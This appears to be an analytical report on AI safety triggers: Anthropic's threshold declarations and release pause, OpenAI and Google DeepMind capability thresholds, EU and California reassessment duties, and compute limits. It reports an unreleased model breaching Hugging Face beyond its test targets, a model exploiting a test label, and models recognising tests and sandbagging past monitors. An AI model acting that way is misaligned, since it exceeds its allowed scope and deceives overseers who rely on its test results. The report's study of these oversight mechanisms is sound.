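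METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean growth of about 76-fold in a year instead of 81-fold, and nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell the two apart. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR put the rate of improvement at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's public wording was accurate as a central estimate, but it gave readers a much clearer impression than Anthropic's own staff had that the company was below the threshold.

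By then, meeting the threshold no longer obliged Anthropic to stop anything. Its cautious public wording therefore counts against the idea that removing the obligation to stop also removes the pressure to stay below the threshold. A company may still prefer not to alarm customers, investors or governments.

METR could describe its conclusions freely but not its reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. That worry is legitimate when the risk is AI progress speeding up, but removing the evidence leaves outsiders to take the word of METR and Anthropic.

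Both reviews arrived more than two months after the August report. In a full external review, Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment within 30 days of receiving the report. Anthropic did not have to get such a review in August, because it had not concluded that any model crossed the research threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for one but, as Mowshowitz noted, had not.

### The threshold met in November

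Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so it also had to describe its risks to investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the same warning in Anthropic's filings.

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
| --- | --- |
| 26 October 2026 | It might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened |
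| 2 November 2026 | It had failed to identify one in time in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November 2026 | It had determined that it had met the threshold |

Anthropic based the determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in the document accompanying the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though this was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model, while the determination was about the direction of the company's research.

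Using a forecast was sensible because benchmark results, like a bank's capital, are lagging indicators. By the time they show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. The Thames reviewers had also acted on a forecast, long before barrier closures reached their limit. But the Environment Agency published its measurements and explained its model, whereas Anthropic's filing did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen some of the forecasts but could not publish them.

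If METR's less likely reading is right and the July models had already crossed the threshold, Anthropic declared it almost four months late. The declaration was early, as a warning should be, if the threshold was still ahead. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the clearest public statement that the trigger had been met was in a document for investors. Anthropic may have been explicit there because companies can be sued for misleading investors.

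The determination should have triggered several duties. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research and regular tests of its models' behaviour. Some of this work began before November. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October, almost three months ahead of schedule, the company completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which it compared with the results of its public reward programme.

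The duty to get a full external review is less certain. It applies when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. In November, Anthropic concluded that it had met the threshold as a company, but not that any particular model had. Read literally, the policy might not require a full external review of the next Risk Report, even though Anthropic has said it met the threshold that the review was meant to accompany.

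### The pause in releases

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the decision in an essay that day. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws that would require companies to assess and test their models and would limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves. He presents Anthropic's own measures as voluntary first steps towards such laws.

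The pause came 20 days after the company declared the threshold met, and it is the most costly step in this history. It supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without committing to do so in advance. The policy had never ruled out such a pause, and version 3.1 had added a reminder that Anthropic could pause whenever it thought appropriate.

But the policy did not require the pause, and Amodei justifies it in his essay with a broader case for slowing down. Customers and competitors therefore cannot tell from the policy what would trigger another pause or end this one. Halting general release also does not by itself slow research inside the company, which is where the threshold measures the danger. Amodei still considers stopping AI development altogether neither feasible nor desirable, though Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

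Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026, when version 3.4 was still in force. The next Risk Report is due by 14 February 2027.

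## Capability thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic replaced its binding safeguards with plans and recommendations in February 2026, but OpenAI still promises not to release a model that crosses a threshold until it has dealt with the risk. Google DeepMind uses an additional alarm meant to go off before a model reaches the threshold. Like Anthropic, both companies write their own rules and judge what the test results mean. Between July 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI announced four times that a model had reached, or might have reached, a new threshold. On one of those occasions, in August 2026, it also halted part of its research.

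### High and Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High as an ability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as one that could open new routes. In biology, High roughly means helping a novice to produce a known pathogen, and Critical means helping an expert to produce a new one.

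The two levels also differ in when they require safeguards. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether they are good enough. The framework sets no numerical standard for that decision. It defines its thresholds fairly specifically, but whether OpenAI can carry on after a model crosses one depends heavily on the judgement of people who want to release it.

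The tests behind a rating involve judgement too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes two new tests for the Critical level in biology. One asks a model to predict how a virus that infects bacteria will evolve over 30 days. OpenAI set an indicative threshold, a score that would suggest dangerous ability, after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The threshold was a prediction error of 9.40 or lower, and Astra's error was 13.13. On the other test, about how coronaviruses enter cells, Astra scored 0.42 against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI acknowledges that such thresholds are difficult to set.

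It also retired two older tests. In one, a model had to identify which of several designed proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some versions of the model inferred that there was only one, because a label in the test software included the phrase "single_true".

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. They mark the abilities at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the company adds protections. When it introduced these levels, Google DeepMind (2024) also promised to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to notice when a model was approaching one.

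When a model does well enough on these tests, it reaches an alert threshold and the company draws up a response plan. In version 2.0 of the framework, which applied from February to September 2025, Google DeepMind expected most plans to focus on preventing model theft and limiting misuse, for example by filtering requests. As with the lead time in the Thames flood plan, the alert is early enough only if the company can build the safeguards before its models reach the critical level.

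Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, is in force in late 2026. It is the fourth version in just under two years, according to the company's own list (Google DeepMind, *Frontier safety*). Google DeepMind (2025) explains that it also applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level, and that its assessments include an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, a further kind of threshold, in some domains. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls these an improvement but describes the new section on governance as thin. It also criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

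### OpenAI's four announcements

The table gives the first model that OpenAI placed at each new level.

| Date | Model | Level | Evidence | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology | OpenAI lacked definitive evidence and acted as a precaution | Safeguards that it had outlined in June |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity | Much better results on coding tasks | Safeguards against misuse, but not the disputed ones against misbehaviour by the model |
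| August to September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system | Paused some research, added monitoring and delayed the release |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | High in AI self-improvement | Tests of AI research work | More monitoring and checks on the model's behaviour |

The biology case is the clearest example of early preparation. In June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts. The following month it released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer by itself, and rated it High. The *GPT-5 System Card* lists the same rating for GPT-5's main reasoning model, released in August. OpenAI's warning therefore came before the safeguards were due. The framework's contribution is less clear, since a company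 worried about biological weapons might have done the same work without one.

### Does a precautionary rating count?

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as High capability because it could not be confident that they were below that threshold. It had not established that either model could help a novice make a biological weapon. A trigger fires only if its condition is met, and nobody knows whether these models met it.

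The ratings make more sense if the working condition was "we cannot rule it out". That condition was met, and OpenAI declared it and had safeguards in place at launch, so the trigger fired. It is also more practical than the written condition, because nobody can safely run the experiment that would settle whether a novice could succeed. Anthropic used the same reasoning when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

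However, these ratings can't count toward a success rate for the written threshold. OpenAI may have responded to a false alarm, if ChatGPT agent was well below High, or responded late, if an earlier model had already reached that level. Caution also required relatively little sacrifice from OpenAI, as it had from Anthropic, because a High rating didn't stop OpenAI from releasing either product.

A rating also stops signaling a change if every new model receives it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, the company treated all three models in that family as High in both biology and cybersecurity, though it adapted the safeguards to each model. Critical was the next threshold that could force OpenAI to do something different.

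### The Gemini 2.5 alerts

Google reported its first prominent alert in 2025, in its technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for the first critical level in cybersecurity, but not the level itself. Google thought a revised model might reach that level within months, so it sped up its work on protections. In August 2025, it reported another alert in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer before answering. This alert was for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

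By Google's account, the cybersecurity alert worked as an early warning, because staff noticed a large improvement, declared it and began preparing before they thought the model was dangerous. But outsiders could not see how much faster the work went or whether the protections were ready in time. A company can also say it has accelerated its efforts without committing to a date.

### Safety documents that came late

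Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published the first model card for it about three weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking commitments it and fifteen other companies had made in May 2024. Google replied that it was keeping them. The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty, so nobody had to rule on the accusation.

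OpenAI had done something similar in February 2025, when it released its deep research tool about three weeks before the tool's system card. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier.

When a company publishes its risk assessment late, staff may still have finished the assessment before launch and taken longer to write it up. But if the public can use a model for three weeks before the company explains its risks, outsiders can't challenge the release decision before it is made. Calling the model "experimental" does little to reduce the danger when anyone can sign up to use it.

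OpenAI has been more punctual with its recent major releases, publishing the system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 on the days the models came out. It kept revising the Astra card for weeks afterwards. On 9 September it expanded the section on the limits of its behavioural tests, adding a caveat that would have been more useful at launch: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

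### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach High in cybersecurity. Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) sets out both sides.

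The framework describes safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project argued that a High cybersecurity rating required these safeguards and that OpenAI seemed to have released the model without them. The accusation mattered legally because a California law, in effect since January, requires large AI companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

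OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but it had explained its interpretation in the safety report published with the model.

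Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent reading from April 2025, long before the dispute, listed safeguards against misaligned models among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating, at least for large-scale internal use, but added "probably". The Midas Project's interpretation was therefore natural, but the text was also unclear. OpenAI had ten months to clarify the wording and did so only when it released the first model to which it applied.

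The Midas Project also disputed the evidence, pointing out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks independently. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on proxies. It had treated uncertainty about biological weapons as a reason to apply safeguards, but here it went ahead without the extra safeguards despite the uncertainty.

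The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling appears to have settled the question, so the case is best classed as unresolved rather than as an override. The condition was never met if OpenAI's reading is right, but if the Midas Project's is right, OpenAI reinterpreted a limit just as it began to apply. Anthropic did much the same when it narrowed its rules on insiders eight days before first using them.

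### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The model was supposed to attack only the targets in a test called ExploitGym, in which models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks.

OpenAI tested the safeguards on its public products after the breach and found that they would have prevented it. OpenAI explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring during development had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, such as its largest training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools.

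The framework's order of thresholds contributed to this gap. A High rating mainly governed what OpenAI released, and the clearest duty to protect development began at Critical. OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, so the strictest rules did not apply when a model caused real damage. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute had concerned the same kind of danger, a model with strong hacking skills acting against its developer's wishes. Nobody has shown that the disputed safeguards would have stopped the breach, but the breach makes OpenAI's narrow reading of the clause look less cautious.

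### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from a few days of tests that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development that had played no part in the breach. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

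The framework gives two ways to reach Critical. A model can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The evidence grew over the following weeks:

- On ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in a browser component, Astra scored 100%. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training.
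- In a newer version with flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, the model also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.
- Working without human guidance, Astra built an attack on a browser in 29 hours. Experts then realised that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break the standard version.
- It took control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

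The results from Irregular, an outside security company, were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) still declared Astra Critical on 1 September, although the company could have used that result, together with the word "many" in its definition, to argue that Astra had not met the threshold. This counts in OpenAI's favour, because the rating was burdensome. Stricter rules had already caused what the company called "great cost and delays to frontier research", and the new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

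It is harder to say which delays the threshold caused. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks in response to the breach. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, and restarted it on 28 August once new security rules were in place. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company presented its new measures as a broader tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the breach. The Critical threshold clearly caused OpenAI to pause work that fell short of the stricter rules and to monitor every use of Astra with tools, though OpenAI might have responded more slowly without the breach.

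The monitoring has its own well-designed trigger. If the software detects a likely violation of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the work. The default is therefore to pause when in doubt, so nobody has to volunteer to call a pause. Having to do so was a common obstacle for hospital staff.

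OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, four weeks after the first warning, and initially limited access to its advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The trigger fired in time for the release decision, since OpenAI re-examined the risk, added safeguards and delayed the launch. But it fired late for development, because Astra already had the ability when the tests detected it, and some work with the model had been running without the protections that a Critical model requires.

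OpenAI had six months of warning, having rated a model High in cybersecurity in February. The rating led it to strengthen its protections against misuse with each later launch, when it had to address that danger anyway. It did much less to contain models during training and testing. In April 2025, according to the outside reading of the framework, OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to the Critical thresholds. It was still defining some of the security requirements in August 2026.

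OpenAI seems to be preparing earlier for the Critical threshold in biology. While Astra's test scores were still well below the indicative thresholds, it began writing four scenarios of how an expert might misuse a model, and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists. The scenarios and workshop helped OpenAI choose further tests and list possible safeguards.

### AI self-improvement and tests that models recognise

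OpenAI's newest rating, for self-improvement, concerns AI research. A model is rated High if it helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the model could solve 78% of 41 real bugs that had taken the company's researchers hours or days to fix, which was below the indicative threshold. Eleven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released a successor that exceeded the threshold (*GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026).

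Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model "we are deploying externally" at this level. The wording leaves open whether an internal model reached it earlier, which would matter because a model can speed up AI research without being released. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting that the model reached the threshold, but doubts that the extra monitoring and checks would be enough in a serious case.

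Mowshowitz also worries about the tests themselves. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and it scored slightly worse on the High-level biology tests. A model that can tell it is being tested might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI has no evidence that this explains the biology scores. But when its researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade their monitors, the model could underperform without being detected. If a future model did this unprompted, it could cross a capability threshold while still scoring below it, and no trigger based on those scores would fire.

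OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework, eleven days after first saying that a model might be Critical. Anthropic had also rewritten its policy as its models approached a threshold, but OpenAI applied its existing Critical rules to Astra in the meantime, and the changes it described would extend safeguards to more of training. OpenAI was still rating models as High or Critical in November.

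## Reassessment duties in AI law and the limits of compute thresholds

AI companies can change the thresholds in their own policies but not the ones set by law. Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of the most capable AI models to assess and reduce the risks, and a California law has applied since January 2026. Both laws leave most decisions about acceptable risk to the company, but they require it to reassess the risks in certain circumstances and report what it finds.

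### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. It sets stricter duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm from abilities that only the most advanced models have. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) describes how to meet these duties, and its safety chapter covers the stricter ones.

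Companies don't have to sign the code. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026 by requesting information, accessing a model or having it recalled.

A company that has signed the code must write a Model Report for the Commission's AI Office before it puts a model on the market. In the report, the company must justify accepting the model's risks and list the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold. Each condition is a re-evaluation trigger, which the US risk register template had no field for.

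If one of the conditions is met, the company must do a full new risk assessment and update the report. It must do the same whenever it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something else has materially undermined its justification. The code's examples include new abilities, new uses, better testing methods, and a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one. A company may therefore have to reassess its own model after an accident at a competitor.

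| Condition | What the company must do | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It has reason to think its justification no longer holds | Reassess the risk and update the Model Report | "Within a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware |
| It plans to release a change to a model that would undermine the justification | The same | Before releasing the change |
| Six months have passed, for its most capable models on the market | Send the AI Office an updated report | Every six months |
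| It has reason to think its safety framework is inadequate, or that it is not following it | Assess the framework | Within 12 months of the last assessment at the latest |
| Its model contributed to a serious incident | Report the incident | Two to 15 days after learning of the model's role |

The first deadline is the weakest, because the company decides both when it has become aware of a problem and what counts as a reasonable time. The six-month update limits the delay, but one exception lets a company skip it if the model's abilities, behaviour and access to tools have not changed, even if attackers have since found new ways to use the model. The general duty would still apply in that case, but only if someone noticed the new uses.

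The incident deadlines are much more precise. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. It must report if it reasonably suspects that the model was involved, and can't wait for proof.

The code also partly separates the people who check risks from those who benefit from accepting them. A company can satisfy the rule on responsibilities by, among other things, assigning risk monitoring to an executive who does not run research or product development. The executives responsible for the risks may still run those areas.

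### Turning the code into company policy

METR has written these duties out as the policy of an imaginary AI company. The code requires quick tests at "appropriate trigger points" during a model's development and use, and lets each company choose the points. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), the company tests a model:

- at each doubling of effective compute;
- after each phase of training that follows the main run;
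- before giving more teams access to it;
- before giving it new tools or using it to run significant internal operations;
- when it shows new abilities on benchmarks.

A doubling rule requires twice as many rounds of tests as Anthropic's original fourfold rule. Several of the other triggers are hard to miss because they depend on the company's own actions. For example, the person who grants the model a new tool can check whether the test has taken place.

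The imaginary company also repeats its full risk assessment before release, every six months for its most capable models, and whenever the assumptions behind accepting a risk change materially. An August 2025 version of the draft gives an example of a measurable threshold for hacking. A model reaches it when it succeeds half the time at challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

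In its example, METR left the hardest part for real companies to fill in, with the note "Add justification for chosen trigger points". It also warns that it does not believe the example "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has a more modest purpose, which *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026) describes as producing evidence about AI risks so that lawmakers can write better policies later. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the act prescribes no particular standards. It only requires developers to disclose whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

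According to the National Law Review, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they materially change the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The state attorney general enforces the act. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether OpenAI had followed its own framework.

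Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The US tax agency's auditors settled for almost the same wording in 2019, after risk owners had chosen dates a year or more away. California at least requires developers to report their chosen schedule to the state in writing.

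### Training compute as a legal trigger

Both laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, to decide which developers have these duties.

| | EU | California |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Effect | The law presumes that the model has systemic risk, which brings the stricter duties | The developer must publish transparency reports, and has further duties if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
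| Models below it | The Commission can still classify a model as having systemic risk | Not covered |
| Who can change it | The Commission | The state legislature |

Compute is a convenient proxy. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and a count of operations is much less open to dispute than whether a model gives "significant help" to a terrorist. In the past, models trained with more compute also tended to be more capable.

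However, developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. In Anthropic's policy, an example of a normal year has algorithms becoming three times as efficient. If that continued, the compute needed to match a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would be:

compute needed after *t* years = 10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ

This gives about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations after one year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two, and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three. The last figure is below even the EU threshold. Because the legal limit stays the same, models trained with less compute than the limit come to have the abilities it was meant to cover.

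This has already begun to happen in California. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He added that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed more than extra compute to recent gains in ability.

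backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training. California counts those stages too, so the comparison with its threshold is fair. A reply to the post points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10²⁶. If any of them did, Anthropic has to publish and follow a framework. But the act requires transparency reports only for models above the threshold, so it would not have required them for most of 2026's Claude models. A rival that built equally capable models and never crossed the threshold would have no duties under the act at all.

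Lowering the threshold would catch more of these models, but also more developers who are well behind the frontier. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ operations for this reason and puts leading models at roughly 10²⁷ (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Kaplan's disclosure suggests that many of them are much closer to the cutoff than that, but Sacks's concern about smaller companies is reasonable. According to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who drafted the EU code's safety chapter assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have to follow it. Efficiency gains will not keep that number down as computing power gets cheaper.

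### Back-up criteria

Under the AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if its abilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. Training it with more than 10²⁵ operations only creates a presumption that they do. The Commission can classify a model below this threshold after considering evidence such as benchmark results and the number of users, and it can change the threshold as algorithms improve. The rules can therefore cover a dangerous model trained with less compute, but only if someone at the Commission notices it and decides to classify it.

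California has no equivalent for an individual model. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Lawmakers replaced that power with an annual review by the Department of Technology, which can only recommend changes to the legislature. The first review is due by 1 January 2027. As of August 2026, the official listing, State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed none filed.

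Kaplan's disclosure is the sort of evidence the review should consider. But according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, the department must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on all three. Benchmark results, by contrast, are available only after training, and outsiders may struggle to reproduce them. The department could therefore complete its review on time, conclude that compute is an increasingly poor guide to danger, and still recommend keeping the compute threshold.

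One alternative is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Loss would reflect efficiency gains that a count of operations misses. But it does not account for reinforcement learning, a later stage that teaches models skills such as writing code, so a model could become much more dangerous while its pretraining loss stayed the same. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but thinks a limit based on loss would need others alongside it.

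### Rules for escalating incidents

Compute thresholds apply before anything has gone wrong, while other triggers apply afterwards. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten incidents. Under these criteria, five incidents qualified for escalation and two for a lesser alert. The other three were discarded, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin.

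Several of the problems came from missing definitions. In one case, people used an AI system to make sexualised fake images without the subjects' consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Another case involved psychological harm to chatbot users. Neither reached the "severe" level in any single category of harm, because the severity scale had no description that fitted emotional dependence or loss of dignity. The cases could be escalated only by grouping many small incidents and assessing them together. Gomez and colleagues conclude that a trigger can work only if someone holds the relevant data and the rules define the harm. Without definitions, rule-makers tend to write thresholds for harms already easy to count, such as deaths and financial losses.

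They found related gaps in the laws. Under SB 53, the theft of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to actual harm, such as an injury. The developer may detect the theft but have no way of learning what the thieves did next. The only trigger they found in SB 53 that does not require confirmed harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls. LexBlog notes that developers must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but this deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents.

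The EU code is stricter here because it counts model theft itself as a cybersecurity breach, which a company must report within five days. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably fall under the same rule, even if nobody was hurt. It is less clear whether SB 53 would cover it.

For harms that build up gradually, Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from banking. Banks expect some fraud and investigate when losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI company could similarly track how many users show signs of serious distress and reassess when the rate changes abnormally. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a trigger that required only some harm would always be on.

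The researchers chose the ten incidents to cover different kinds of risk, so the results don't give a failure rate. They also tested their own criteria, and they based their criticisms of the two laws mostly on the legal texts.

### Results so far

There is no clear public example yet of either law causing a company to reassess a risk. It may have happened without becoming public, because the AI Office receives the full Model Reports while the public gets summaries at most, and California keeps the summaries of internal risk assessments confidential. Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports, but under its voluntary policy.

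More evidence should appear in 2027, when California's attorney general has to start publishing annual reports. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. California also announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

SB 53 does not require independent audits. An earlier version would have required them from 2030, but lawmakers dropped that provision before passing the bill.

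## Why triggers fail: wording, detection and incentives compared

In most of the cases so far, the people who had to obey a trigger could also move it. The table lists each case's trigger type, the main step at which it failed and who could override it. "Power to change" marks cases where a review could no longer alter the decision.

| Case | Trigger | Where it broke | Outcome | Who could override it |
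| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shuttle O-rings, 1985 | Event | Power to change | Overridden | Booster project manager |
| Shuttle foam strike, 2002 | Event | Declaration | Missed | Shuttle programme managers |
| Shuttle waivers unreviewed for ten years | Date, if any | Timing | Late or missed | Shuttle programme managers |
| Accepted risks at the US tax agency | Date | Timing | 19 of 20 late or missed | Risk owners, who chose the dates |
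| Expired authorisations at OPM | Date | Timing | Late, then overridden | Chief information officer |
| JPMorgan's trading limits, 2012 | Threshold | Power to change | Overridden | Chief executive and senior managers |
| US bank capital rule in the financial crisis | Threshold | Measurement | Late | Nobody at the bank |
| Silicon Valley Bank's interest-rate measures | Threshold | Measurement | Overridden | The bank's managers |
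| Code comments awaiting a fix | Event | Measurement | Developers removed 30 of 40 | Any developer on the project |
| Hospital call criteria | Threshold | Declaration | Mostly missed | Ward staff |
| Thames flood walls, 2023 | Date | None | On time | Environment Agency |
| Anthropic's three-monthly tests, 2024 | Date | Timing | Three days late | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's weapons threshold, 2025 | Threshold | None | On time | Anthropic |
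| Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold, February 2026 | Threshold | Declaration | Disputed | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's new research threshold, November 2026 | Threshold | Measurement, if anywhere | On time or almost four months late | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's biology threshold, 2025 | Threshold | None | On time, as a precaution | OpenAI's leadership |
| Safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Threshold | Wording | Unresolved | OpenAI's leadership |
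| GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability | Threshold | Measurement | On time for release, late for development | OpenAI's leadership |
| Gemini 2.5 cybersecurity alert | Threshold | None known | On time, by Google's account | Google DeepMind |
| California's compute threshold, 2026 | Threshold | Measurement | Missed most of the year's Claude models | State legislature |

These counts are not failure rates, because the cases were chosen for being unusually well documented. The EU's reassessment duties are left out because there is no public example of their use yet.

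### Vague wording

Only one of the twenty triggers, OpenAI's rule on safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, clearly failed because of its wording. Vague wording is probably a more common problem than that suggests, because if nobody can tell whether a condition has been met, nobody can record that the organisation missed it.

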